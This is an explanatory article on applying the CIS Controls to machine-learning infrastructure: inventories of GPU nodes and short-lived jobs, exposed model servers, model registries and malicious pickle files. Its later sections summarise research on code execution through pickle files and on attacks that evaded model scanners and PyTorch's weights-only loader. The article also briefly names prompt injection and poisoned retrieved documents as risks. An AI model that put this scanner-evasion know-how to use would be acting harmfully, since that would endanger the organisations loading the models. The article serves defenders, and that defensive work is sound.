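# Applying the CIS Controls to machine-learning infrastructure and model serving

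## The CIS Controls and the parts of a machine-learning system

The CIS Critical Security Controls, or CIS Controls, are a prioritised list of 153 measures for protecting an organisation's computers, accounts and data from common attacks. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American nonprofit, publishes the list, and volunteers from companies, government and universities help to write and revise it. They designed it for ordinary enterprise IT, such as laptops, office servers, e-mail and staff accounts. A company that trains or runs machine-learning models has all of these, but it also has racks of graphics processors (GPUs) that may work on a single calculation for weeks, very large files that hold the finished models, and network services that let customers query the models. The Controls can cover this equipment, but only after someone has decided what counts as a device on a GPU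 cluster, who or what holds an account there, and which events to log.

### Origins and structure

In the mid-2000s Tony Sager led a group at the US National Security Agency that searched for vulnerabilities in technology and kept finding the same ones. Sager recalls in *What's in a Name?* that good defensive guidance was plentiful by then but overwhelmed most people, who most often asked what to do first. A meeting on that question produced a two-page letter of advice to friends in the US government. The letter grew into a volunteer project under the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the project produced a list of 20 controls. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, then took over maintaining the list, which most people called the SANS Top 20. According to CIS's *The Ongoing Evolution of the CIS Critical Security Controls*, the first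 list dates from 2008 and CIS took ownership in 2015.

The editors of the earliest versions tested their recommendations against a list of publicly known attacks. *CIS Critical Security Controls Version 8.1* (CIS, 2025) describes the methods added since. From 2013, CIS matched the Controls to the data in Verizon's report on breaches. For its more recent Community Defense Model, CIS chose the five types of attack it considers most important, broke each into the techniques attackers use, and worked out which measures counter them. The Controls' priorities therefore reflect the attacks that enterprises in general suffer. Theft of a trained model or tampering with training data would presumably be rare in such data, so a measure's absence from the Controls is weak evidence about how much it matters to an AI company.

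CIS divides the list into 18 Controls, each covering one subject, such as Inventory and Control of Enterprise Assets (Control 1) or Audit Log Management (Control 8). Each Control contains numbered measures, called safeguards, which organisations implement. Control 1 has five, numbered 1.1 to 1.5, and Control 2, on software, has seven. For each Control, CIS also explains how attackers exploit its absence and which tools help to carry it out.

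This arrangement dates from Version 8, published in May 2021, in which CIS grouped the measures by activity instead of by who manages the device, and so cut the Controls from 20 to 18. Version 8.1 followed in June 2024 with revised asset classes, a fuller glossary and a new label for governance measures. In Version 8.1.2, dated March 2025, CIS writes that it is already working on ideas for Version 9 and that artificial intelligence is one of the developments it is watching. Version 9 does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, and the *CIS Controls v8.1.2 AI Security Guidance Workbook*, published that July, still builds on Version 8.1.2 (CIS, 2026).

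The CIS Controls contain 153 safeguards, more than most organisations can implement at once. CIS used to list the Controls in order of urgency, but found that small organisations could get stuck on early safeguards and never reach later ones such as backups. In Version 7.1 it introduced three Implementation Groups instead. Each group includes the safeguards of the one before, and each organisation decides which group it belongs to. The first group has 56 safeguards, the second adds 74 and the third adds 23.

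| Group | Safeguards in total | The organisation CIS has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| IG1 | 56 | Small or medium-sized, with little security expertise and data of low sensitivity; its main concern is to stay in operation |
| IG2 | 130 | Employs people to run and protect its IT, often holds sensitive client information, can withstand short interruptions |
| IG3 | 153 | Employs specialists in several branches of security; a successful attack could do significant harm to the public |

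CIS advises every organisation to start with IG1, which it calls "essential cyber hygiene" and which aims at general, untargeted attacks. Only the safeguards added at IG3 are chosen to counter targeted attacks by a sophisticated adversary and attacks through flaws that have no patch yet. An organisation's group depends largely on its size and staffing, so a company of forty people may be placed in a lower group even if its one model is worth stealing.

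### Asset classes and the wording of a safeguard

CIS labels every safeguard with the kind of asset it concerns, and recognises six kinds: devices, software, data, users, network and documentation.

Devices include anything that can store or process data, whether physical, virtual or in the cloud, such as servers, laptops, phones, network equipment and connected sensors. They also include removable media such as USB drives. Under CIS's definition, a server can exist in a short-lived container, a package that isolates a program and its libraries from the rest of the machine, so a process that runs for ten minutes on a GPU server can count as a device. Software covers operating systems, applications, the libraries and programming interfaces they use, and firmware, the code in a device's own memory chips. Data covers sensitive data, logs, and anything on paper or on a removable drive. CIS defines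 sensitive data partly by the harm its unauthorized release or destruction would cause.

The class of users includes employees, contractors and outside providers, along with standard user accounts, administrator accounts, and the service accounts that programs use. CIS recommends that each administrator account belong to a single user. Each service account should serve one specific function and have an assigned owner who is responsible for its use. The ownership requirement applies to a handful of background programs in an office, but to a large share of the activity on a training cluster, where automated jobs do much of the work.

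The Network class covers the equipment and services that connect devices, and the design of those connections. CIS points out that a switch therefore belongs to two classes. The Documentation class covers policies, plans, procedures and diagrams.

Safeguard 1.1 is a good example of how CIS words a measure. It begins with an action, which is to establish and maintain an inventory of all assets that can store or process data. It then lists what to record for each asset: the hardware address, the machine name, the owner, the department, whether the asset has approval to connect, and the network address "if static". Tools for managing mobile devices can help "where appropriate". The last sentence calls for a review of the inventory "bi-annually, or more frequently", which in practice means at least twice a year. CIS also labels the safeguard with a security function, Identify, which is one of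 the functions it takes from the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Control 1 has four other safeguards. An organisation must have a process for dealing with unauthorised assets every week (1.2) and run a tool that actively searches the network for assets every day (1.3). It must also update the inventory at least weekly, using the logs of the service that assigns network addresses (1.4) and the findings of a tool that passively listens for devices (1.5). Safeguards 1.1 and 1.2 belong to IG1, IG2 adds 1.3 and 1.4, and IG3 adds 1.5.

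When the asset is a rented GPU server rather than a laptop, a safeguard's action may still make sense while its interval or qualifier causes problems. An inventory of such servers is worth keeping, but a review twice a year reveals little about machines that a cloud provider creates in the morning and deletes at night. A hardware address identifies a server in a rack but is of little use for identifying a container. Qualifiers such as "where appropriate" cause a different difficulty because they leave an organisation to judge whether a measure applies. Organisations must often make that judgement about machine-learning software, much of which began as research code.

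### From training data to the inference endpoint

A machine-learning model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that combines them with an input to compute an output. Training uses examples to adjust the numbers until the outputs are good enough. The example company, which is invented, trains a language model and sells access to it. It has one model registry and 64 servers with eight GPUs each, or 512 GPUs in all. Its model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), so the weights take up 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB, which fits on a portable drive. Customers send 10 million requests a day, an average of about 116 per second.

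The model starts as training data. For a language model, this is mostly text and code from websites, books, licensed collections and sometimes the company's own users. Engineers filter it, remove duplicates, cut it into short units called tokens, and put the result on storage that the whole cluster can read. Many people often contribute to this stage, and it draws on more outside sources than any later one.

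The training cluster is a group of servers, called nodes, joined by a fast network. No single GPU could finish the calculation in a reasonable time, so the training program divides the work among many GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over the network at every step. Engineers usually submit a job to the orchestrator, software such as Kubernetes or Slurm, and specify which program to run and how many GPUs it needs. The orchestrator then finds free nodes and starts the program on them. Anyone with full control of the orchestrator can therefore run code on all 512 GPUs without logging in to any node.

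A long training run on hundreds of GPUs will probably meet some hardware failure, so the training program saves a checkpoint at intervals. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights together with the training state, which is the other numbers the program needs to continue where it left off. After a failure, the engineers restart from the latest checkpoint. Because it includes the training state, a full checkpoint of the example company's model usually takes up several times 140 GB, and a run can leave dozens on shared storage. The late ones contain a nearly finished model. A forgotten folder of checkpoints may be as useful to a thief as the release version, and the company is likely to watch it less closely.

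When a training run ends, engineers test the model and enter it in the model registry, the service that stores model versions, their metadata and their approval status. The metadata typically records who trained a version, on which data, and how it did in tests. Some registries hold the weight files, while others hold only a pointer to files stored elsewhere, so anyone with permission to change that storage can change the model. The company uses the registry to approve versions for release to customers, so anyone who can alter the registry can alter what customers get.

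The weights go from the registry to the serving software, such as vLLM or Triton, which loads them into GPU memory and answers requests (inference). A model with 140 GB of weights needs at least two 80 GB GPUs, and operators commonly spread it over more to leave room for requests in progress. The example company runs several copies of the model side by side to keep up with traffic, each with a full set of weights in memory.

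The inference endpoint is the network address at which the deployed model accepts requests. In a carefully built service, customers' requests first pass through a gateway, a proxy in front of the endpoints that authenticates each caller, limits how much the caller may send, and logs the request. The log may record only metadata, such as the time, caller, model version and request length. A log that also keeps the text of prompts and responses is called a content log. The example company's gateway writes one entry per request, or 10 million a day, so a content log would soon contain a great deal that customers would not want anyone to read.

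Most of these parts fit clearly into one of CIS's six classes. Nodes are devices. The orchestrator, registry service, serving software and gateway are software, and training data and logs are data. Jobs run under service accounts, which belong with the users. Weights and checkpoints are harder to place because they are files of numbers that also determine what a program does.

### CIS's own guidance for AI systems

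CIS accepts that its Controls need interpretation for AI systems, and on 20 April 2026 it published three guides to applying Version 8.1 to them. In its announcement, CIS (2026) names two security companies as co-authors: Astrix Security, which works on the credentials that software agents use, and Cequence Security, which protects applications and their APIs. Both have a commercial interest in the problems they describe, which may have influenced the guides' emphasis but is no reason to doubt the advice.

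CIS's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026), the Companion Guide for short, covers the model itself. CIS describes its scope as text-centric generative AI, from training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples) through deployment, inference and monitoring to retirement. A model that reads X-ray images falls outside that scope, although its cluster and registry may be just like those of a language model. CIS acknowledges that it wrote the Controls before generative AI became an enterprise platform, but maintains that many safeguards, including those on asset management, identity and logging, still map directly to AI systems. For other risks it calls for explicit additional measures, including control over changes to prompts and guardrails, records of where models and datasets came from, and the means to contain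 an AI-driven process quickly when it behaves unexpectedly.

CIS's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer* recommends that enterprises treat models like software artifacts, with fixed versions, registries, integrity checks and rules for retirement. This advice applies directly to the example company's registry. In its summaries of the Companion Guide, however, CIS mostly stresses what enters and leaves a model, which it considers the primary attack surface: manipulated prompts, poisoned documents that a system retrieves and passes to the model, and sensitive text in outputs and logs. That emphasis suits a business that uses a language model in its daily operations. A company that trains one must also defend an orchestrator, checkpoint storage and a registry, and the ordinary safeguards remain the starting point for those.

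CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) covers systems in which a language model plans a task, calls tools and acts over several steps, with people supervising only part of the time or not at all. CIS's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (2026) covers one widely discussed way to connect the model to those tools. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard that gives different models and agents the same way to reach outside tools and data, with permission granted separately for each capability. According to CIS's *Securing the Integration Protocol*, a request from a model is not an authorisation decision, so the server or gateway must check the identity, token and permissions behind each call. Astrix Security's *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* contains the same rule. The rule applies equally to an agent that submits training jobs or moves files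 in a registry, whether or not it uses the protocol.

In *Applying the CIS Controls to Real-World AI Environments*, CIS says it split its guidance into three parts, for models, agents and the protocol, because treating them as one security surface would blur important boundaries and no single layer can enforce security from end to end. Under this guidance, an enterprise cleans inputs at the model layer, constrains planning at the agent layer, and authorises and logs actions at the protocol layer.

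The workbook of 27 July 2026 presents this material as an interactive spreadsheet. Teams can filter the safeguards by function and asset type, assign owners, and track what they have put in place across models, agents and protocol components. CIS organises the workbook under asset visibility and governance, secure software and supply chain management, and data protection. Access control and logging don't have their own headings, though CIS mentions monitoring permissions and system activity among the workbook's uses.

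How much an organisation has to secure depends on where the model runs. The Companion Guide separates three cases, which CIS considers to have radically different obligations. An endpoint-hosted model runs on a user's own machine, for instance in a desktop program or a local notebook (an interactive document for running code). An enterprise-hosted model runs in the organisation's private cloud or on its GPU cluster. A SaaS-hosted (software as a service) model runs at a provider, and the organisation reaches it through the provider's programming interface. In "endpoint-hosted", "endpoint" means a laptop or desktop computer, not an inference endpoint.

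The example company is an enterprise host, responsible for every part of the system from the shared storage to the gateway. Its customers see nothing behind the gateway and are like an organisation whose model runs at a provider. They can protect their own access keys and decide what to put in a prompt, but they depend on the company for everything else. If one of the company's engineers copies a smaller model to a laptop to try out an idea, that laptop becomes an endpoint host, and the weights on it won't appear in any inventory of the cluster.

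## Keeping an inventory of training nodes, jobs and inference servers

Control 1 requires an organisation to know what equipment it has. The example company's 64 nodes are easy to track because they are expensive, stay in their racks for years, and have purchase invoices. The programs running on them are harder to track. CIS's definition of a server includes short-lived containers, so the inventory should include even a two-hour training job and every copy of the serving software that starts when traffic rises and stops when it falls.

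### The five safeguards on a cluster

For a container, the machine name and network address in safeguard 1.1 are no more useful than the hardware address, because the name often ends in a random string and the network address is rarely static. The owner and approval are still useful, and the orchestrator can supply both if it rejects any job that doesn't name a responsible person or team.

For equipment in racks, staff can do the twice-yearly review by walking along the rows with a list. For jobs, the company can check whether every cluster and cloud account still sends its records to the inventory. The number of exposed systems can grow quickly between reviews. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines. The internet-scanning company Censys found two OpenClaw control panels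 open to the internet on 11 January 2026, six days after the first release that included one. By 7 April, the count was 85,478.

Safeguard 1.2 calls for a weekly process to deal with unauthorised assets, which the organisation may remove, quarantine or bar from connecting remotely. On that schedule, an asset that appears at a random time goes unaddressed for three and a half days on average. A short job has ended by then, so the organisation has to act against whatever started it, such as an account, a container image or a scheduled task. Disconnecting a whole node needs more care, because it would halt any training run that uses the node and lose the work since the last checkpoint. Unless they suspect an intruder, engineers can stop the orchestrator from sending the node new jobs, wait for the next checkpoint, and then isolate the node.

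The address-assignment logs in safeguard 1.4 have an advantage over scans because they record an asset even if it has gone by the time anyone reads them. But they cover only machines that request an address from the company's service. Containers usually get their addresses from the orchestrator's network software, and a Slurm job typically runs under its node's address. The safeguard also allows "address management tools" as a source, so a company can reasonably include the orchestrator's records of the addresses it assigns. The passive discovery in 1.5 has a similar gap. Two containers on one node can exchange traffic that never reaches a switch, and GPUs in different nodes usually communicate over a separate fast network that a tool on the office network can't monitor.

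### How often a scan finds a short-lived asset

Safeguard 1.3 requires an active discovery tool, which sends packets to a range of addresses and records which ones answer, to run at least daily. Suppose the tool runs every T hours and an asset exists for L hours, starting at a moment unrelated to the scan schedule. The tool can find the asset only if a scan falls within those L hours. When L is shorter than T, this happens for a fraction L/T of the possible starting times. When L is at least as long as T, it always happens. The probability of discovery is therefore

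P = min(1, L/T)

For a two-hour job and a daily scan, P = 2/24, or 8.3%. The table gives other combinations.

| Lifetime of the asset | Hourly scan | Daily scan | Weekly scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 2 hours | 100% | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| 8 hours | 100% | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 days | 100% | 100% | 42.9% |

If the example company runs 300 two-hour jobs a day, spread evenly, a daily scan finds only the jobs running at that moment, on average 300 × 2/24 = 25, and misses the other 275. Scanning every two hours would find them all, but a container that runs for ten minutes would again have only an 8.3% chance of being found.

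The formula overstates the scanner's chance of finding a job because it assumes that jobs start independently of the scan schedule. If engineers run their short jobs in working hours and the scan runs at three in the morning, the scanner may never find one, however many days it runs. The formula also assumes that the scanner can recognise a job, but a scan of a node running a Slurm job normally shows only the node.

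Attackers can find a new model server before a daily scan does. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy model servers that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put on the internet in late October. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and a daily scan would have had a 21% chance (5/24) of finding the server by then. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests were for inventory information (model lists or software versions), and only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything. Zenity Labs recorded similar reconnaissance on its own decoys between February and June 2026.

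### Building the inventory from records

The systems that create short-lived assets keep records of them, so a company can collect those records instead of trying to detect each asset while it exists. This agrees with CIS's general advice on Control 1. CIS warns that there is rarely a single source of truth and recommends combining sources such as cloud portals, purchase orders and logs, then removing duplicates.

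The company first records each node's hardware, entering the serial numbers of the server, its eight GPUs and its network cards. These come from the purchase documents and the management controller, a small separate computer inside the server that reports on its parts. A GPU has no network address of its own, so a network scan will not list it. A node may also have one network card for each GPU and another for ordinary traffic, which gives it nine hardware addresses where safeguard 1.1 seems to expect one. Because technicians swap failed GPUs, the company should check every day or so that the recorded serial numbers match those the nodes report.

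The orchestrator supplies the inventory's data on jobs and on replicas, which are the running copies of a deployed model. Kubernetes emits an event when it starts or stops a container, and Slurm can write each job's user, nodes, start and end to an accounting database. The inventory uses these records to log each job's start and end times as they occur, so a two-hour job stays on record after it finishes. Kubernetes deletes its event records after an hour by default, so the company has to copy them continuously. It should also fetch the full list of running jobs from time to time, in case it missed events when a connection dropped.

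For rented machines, the company queries the cloud provider's API in every region and every account it holds. The provider's activity log shows instances created and deleted between queries. Stopped instances also belong in the inventory, because the disk of a stopped GPU server may still hold a copy of the model weights. CIS notes that virtual machines are hard to track when they are shut down or paused.

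The last step is to reconcile the three sets of records. Every job should run on a known node or cloud instance, and every node in the orchestrator should appear in the hardware record or the provider's list. If a node appears in neither, someone may have connected it without approval, or nobody may have recorded its purchase. If the hardware record lists a node that the orchestrator doesn't, the node may be broken, under repair, stolen, or in use by someone who bypasses the orchestrator. Staff should promptly investigate any GPU that is busy without a recorded job, since an engineer may have logged in directly or an intruder may be mining cryptocurrency.

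Network scans are still useful for finding equipment missing from all of these records, such as a GPU workstation under a desk. Such equipment usually stays in place for weeks, so a daily scan has a good chance of finding it if it responds to network probes.

The company also needs fields that safeguard 1.1 doesn't list, and has to define the owner more exactly than an office would.

| Field | Where the value comes from | What it is for |
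|---|---|---|
| Owner | The job's submission record, traced from the service account to a person or team | Deciding whom to ask about an unexpected job |
| GPU type | Hardware record or cloud instance type | Finding all the machines that a flaw in one product affects |
| Driver and firmware version | A program on the node | Finding nodes that lack a fix |
| Model loaded | Serving software, matched to a version in the model registry | Finding every server that holds a withdrawn or stolen model |
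| Exposure to the internet | A connection test from outside the company's network | Finding servers that outsiders can reach |

The model field should point to the registry's own inventory of model files, so the company doesn't maintain two lists. Reading the configuration isn't enough to determine whether a server is exposed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, explains how it can mislead for Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own machine. The Docker example in Ollama's documentation publishes the server's port, and Docker, a widely used container program, makes published ports reachable from other machines by default. Docker's traffic also bypasses ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, so the port may be open even though an administrator sees a rule that blocks it.

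### Model servers exposed to the internet

Several groups have scanned the internet for exposed model servers, mostly for Ollama. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS with Censys, reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 distinct Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, so somebody had opened each of these hosts to the network, knowingly or not.

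Far fewer than 175,108 hosts were online at any one time. SentinelLABS observed 36% of the total exactly once, and the 13% it observed more than 100 times produced nearly 76% of the data. The 7.23 million observations over 293 days average about 24,700 a day, which is also roughly how many hosts were online together if the scanner recorded each reachable host about once a day. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports a similar number, 21,100, for one day in September 2025. Censys suspected that many were decoys, because over 70% of the hosts on one large Amazon network offered 49 or more services. Excluding hosts with more than 45 services left about 10,600, of which some 1,500 answered at least one of two test prompts. Over a quarter of the Ollama servers used a port other than the default, so a company that checks its own addresses should scan every port.

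An older and larger count shows how much the total depends on the method. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports 320,102 services found by 20 April 2025. Hou and colleagues queried FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, for the typical ports, page titles and headers of 15 products. Sample checks suggested that 2.8% of the services were misidentified. The total includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which are tools for writing code and not model servers, and 6,206 services that shared one domain name and two network addresses. When Hou and colleagues sent requests to all 155,423 Ollama services, only 22,831, or 15%, gave a meaningful reply. Many of the servers in FOFA's index may already have gone offline.

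Later counts don't establish a clear trend for Ollama. Cisco found 1,139 servers through the search engine Shodan in September 2025, and *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, reports about 25,000 from Shodan in April 2026. But Censys found 10,600 likely genuine hosts in that same September, so much of the apparent 22-fold rise probably reflects better coverage by Shodan. The most recent figure is lower. According to Cornelißen, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers in a scan on 10 November 2026. I estimate that about ten thousand are open on a given day, give or take a factor of two or three.

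Repeated scans by Censys give better evidence of growth for AI software more broadly. Censys counted 164,088 addresses with such software in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63%, as Pogorelec reports. The count spans 44 products, and 43% of the July total was n8n, a workflow tool that connects AI agents to other services. An earlier preview by Censys (2026) covered 43 tools and gave higher totals, rising from about 183,000 to 294,000, but the growth rate was similar. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, adds that the findings don't establish whether attackers could exploit these systems.

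Rapid7's scan found signs of intrusion in the lists of installed models on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%), such as models that someone had loaded from a bare network address. Some of these entries dated from June and were still there in November. An owner who regularly compared the list with the "model loaded" field of an inventory could have noticed them, although an intruder can also delete such entries. Rapid7 sent no prompts to the models and didn't know which software versions the servers ran.

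These counts are weak evidence about companies like the example company. Hou and colleagues could not separate businesses from hobbyists, and SentinelLABS could not classify the network type of 16% to 19% of its hosts, depending on the method. Hou and colleagues found only 6,077 services running vLLM, which is more common in large deployments. A post on longform.social suggests that such servers usually sit behind a proxy, in which case an outside scanner would see only the proxy.

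### Laptops and personal cloud accounts

An internal scan can miss a model on an employee's laptop even when the laptop is in the office. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the laptop itself, so the scan lists the laptop but not the model. An internet-wide scan misses it for the same reason. To find the model, the company needs a management program on the laptop that reports installed software, running processes and unusually large files. This works only on laptops the company manages.

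An internal scan misses a server in a personal cloud account because the server is outside the scanned address range, and the provider's interface lists only instances in accounts the company can access. Safeguard 1.1 still covers assets that regularly connect to the company's network but are outside its control, so a privately rented GPU server that fetches training data every night belongs in the inventory. Akamai (2026), which sells security products, reports that nearly half of enterprise AI use bypasses corporate security, but that figure covers AI use in general and doesn't show how many employees rent their own servers.

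The company can look for such servers indirectly by checking expense claims for GPU rentals, connections from its network to rental firms' addresses, and large downloads from its storage. Downloading all 140 GB of the example company's weights at once should stand out in the storage logs. If an employee pays for the server privately and uploads the weights from a home connection, that download may be the only evidence the company has.

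## Inventory and integrity checks for models in a registry

The "model loaded" field in the server inventory points to an entry in the model registry, so it is only as reliable as that entry. What the entry should contain depends on the model's CIS asset class, and model weights fit two of those classes.

### Software, sensitive data or both

CIS defines software as "sets of data and instructions" that direct a computer to complete a task. Weights contain no instructions in the usual sense, but they determine what the serving software produces. CIS also expects an organisation to keep sensitive data "private, accurate, reliable, and available". The example company's weights are also sensitive data, since a competitor with a copy could sell the same service.

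If weights are software, most of Control 2 applies, along with two safeguards from Control 16 on application security.

| Safeguard | What CIS asks for | Applied to models |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | A software inventory, reviewed twice a year | One record per model version, written when the version enters the registry |
| 2.2 | Only supported software counts as authorised; monthly check | A named team answers for faults in each model |
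| 2.3 | Removal of unauthorised software, or a documented exception; monthly review | Finding and unloading models that the registry doesn't list |
| 2.4 | Automated inventory tools | Searching nodes and shared storage for weight files |
| 2.5 | Technical controls so that only authorised software runs | Serving software that loads only approved versions |
| 2.6 | Only authorised libraries may load into a process | A fixed set of libraries in each serving container |
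| 16.4 | A bill of materials for third-party components; monthly check | A list of base models, datasets and packages |
| 16.5 | Up-to-date components from trusted sources, or evaluation before use | Checks on every downloaded model |

Only the first three safeguards belong to IG1. A small company in that group must therefore list its models, but it does not have to control which ones its servers load.

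Safeguard 2.2 is hard to apply to models because publishers rarely patch a released model. They publish a new one and leave the old one on the hub unchanged. A company can reasonably treat a model as supported if one of its own teams tests it and can replace it.

A company can easily satisfy Safeguard 2.5 on paper without controlling its models. The allowlisting tools CIS describes check the name, location or hash of an executable program. The serving software is an executable, but the weights are a file it opens, so an approved server could load an unapproved model. The company has to add its own check when the server loads a model. Safeguard 2.6 gives compiled libraries as examples, which covers the GPU libraries but not the plain Python files in most packages.

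If weights are sensitive data, Control 3 requires the company to list them (3.2), limit access to those who need it (3.3), set minimum and maximum retention times (3.4) and dispose of copies securely (3.5). IG2 adds a classification label (3.7), and IG3 adds a log of access, modification and disposal (3.14). Control 3 also covers encryption.

A company should apply both the software safeguards in Control 2 and the data safeguards in Control 3 to its models, because Control 3 does not require checking where a downloaded model came from or whether its file can run code, and Control 2 does not cover disposing of old copies or recording who read them. Data protection matters even for a model that anyone can download. Such a model holds no secret, which makes it the strongest case for using the software safeguards alone, but its accuracy and reliability still matter, and a version fine-tuned on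 customer records may reproduce some of those records. CIS describes model security as a data, configuration and supply-chain problem.

When the company withdraws a model, CIS Safeguard 2.3 calls for removing it, but Safeguard 3.4 may require the company to keep it for a time. The company can satisfy both by keeping one archived copy that no serving account can read.

### The record for one model version

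Safeguard 2.1 requires a title, publisher, date of first use and business purpose for each piece of software. Where appropriate, the record also includes the web address, version, deployment mechanism, decommission date and number of licences. These fields suit a purchased program. Suppose the example company chooses an openly available model with 8 billion parameters (16 GB at two bytes each) to screen customers' requests for abuse. The company keeps the title, version and purpose fields for this model and rewrites the others.

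| Field | Nearest item in 2.1 | What to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Publisher, web address | Hub, account, repository, exact revision and download date |
| Base model | None | The model it was fine-tuned from, linked to that model's own record |
| Licence | Number of licences | Terms of use, including limits on commercial use or redistribution |
| Hash | None | A cryptographic fingerprint of every file |
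| Training-data reference | None | The dataset version, or "undisclosed" |
| File format | None | The format found by inspecting the file |
| Approver | None | The person who allowed its use, and the date |
| Places deployed | Deployment mechanism | A link to the server inventory |
| Retirement date | Decommission date | The planned date, later replaced by the actual one |

Software should fill in most of these fields when the model arrives, because people tend to fill in missing entries from memory at the next half-yearly review. Publishers often disclose little about their training data, and an entry of "undisclosed" is more useful to an investigator than a guess. For its own model, the company can record the hash of a file that lists every training file, which identifies the dataset version without copying the data into the registry.

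Safeguard 16.4 calls for an inventory of third-party components, "often referred to as a 'bill of materials'". In practice this is a machine-readable file, and the two dominant formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX, from the security nonprofit OWASP, has had a component type for machine-learning models since version 1.5, with fields for architecture, task and datasets. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added profiles for AI systems and datasets in version 3.0, including a way to link a model to its training data. Cosign, the container-signing tool from the open-source Sigstore project, supports both formats.

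If a publisher reports a flaw in a base model, the company can search its bills of materials for that model's hash to find the versions descended from it. The search misses any version whose bill of materials omits the base model. A bill of materials that the training job generates automatically is more likely to be complete than one an engineer writes before an audit.

### Why loading a model file can run code

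*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides model formats into code-based and data-based ones. The most common code-based format is pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python. Most instructions put a number or a piece of text on a stack, or combine such items into a list. Others import a function by name and call it with arguments taken from the file.

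Python needs those calls to rebuild complicated objects, but by default it doesn't restrict which functions a file may name. A malicious file can therefore name one that runs operating-system commands. The commands run as the model loads, before it serves any requests, and with all the permissions of the account that loads it.

Safetensors, released in 2022 by Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, is a data-based format. Each file starts with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each array of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for importing or calling anything. A bug in the loader could still create a vulnerability, although Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *PickleBall* that the format has passed independent security audits. The format also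 protects only the weights file. Many repositories include Python files as well, and some libraries will run them if the user allows it.

Sources disagree about the risk of some other formats. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, as open to code injection. Kellas and colleagues classify it as a format that attackers could abuse in specific settings, with no known real attacks. A company can avoid the dispute by accepting safetensors and treating everything else as code until someone has examined it.

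Pickle is much less common among new models than among old ones. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% (929 of 10,023) of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The difference overstates the decline, because Kellas and colleagues included repositories of every age and identified the format by file extension alone.

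Old repositories also remain in heavy use. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a rise in monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. By Kellas and colleagues' count, about 1.7 billion of those downloads went to repositories that also offered safetensors, so many users may never have opened a pickle file.

The example company probably produces pickle files itself, because PyTorch, the most widely used training library, writes them by default. Checkpoints often contain objects other than plain arrays, and if the training program loads them without restrictions, anyone who can replace a checkpoint can run code on the cluster at the next restart.

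### Malicious files and scanners

Researchers have found few malicious models relative to the number they searched. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites one search that found 91 among about 760,000 models on Hugging Face (0.012%) and another that found 14 among 12,793 (0.11%). Neither search could count the malicious models its detector missed. Kellas and colleagues report that almost all known malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, and that their payloads include credential theft and remote control of the victim's machine. They also cite a study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year.

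A scanner usually reads a pickle's instructions without running them and compares the functions they name with a list of forbidden or permitted ones. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on 685 pickle files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result. ModelScan processed only 69.5% of them but raised no false alarms. PickleScan processed 98.4% and flagged 22.8% of those as dangerous, although Qin and colleagues classed them all as harmless. Fickling processed nearly everything and flagged 99.4%. Files that Hugging Face hadn't managed to scan may be unusual, but it marked about a third of the 8,859 it had scanned as "caution".

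Because malicious files are rare, false alarms far outnumber real ones. Suppose a company scans 10,000 pickle files, of which 11 (0.11%) are malicious, and its scanner catches all 11. At the 25.1% false-alarm rate that Qin and colleagues measured for PickleScan on a slightly larger set, the scanner also flags about 2,500 harmless files, so about one alarm in 230 is real. Staff who investigate hundreds of harmless files will probably start approving flagged files without investigating them.

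Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, also considers how a file uses each function. It missed none of 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. That false-alarm rate would cut the false alarms in the example to about 70, a large improvement. However, zero misses in 92 is compatible with a true miss rate of around 3%, and attackers with access to the scanner can design new files to evade it.

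Pradhan and colleagues tried three attacks against ten existing scanners, and the most successful evaded detection 63% of the time. It also got past PyTorch's "weights-only" loader, which permits only a short list of functions and is now the default. Kellas and colleagues found that the loader would reject at least one model in 219 of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories (15.4%), and some library maintainers switch it off to keep their models working. Scanning is worthwhile because it stops known attacks with little effort, but a clean result shouldn't count as the evaluation that safeguard 16.5 requires.

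### Quarantine, conversion and hashing

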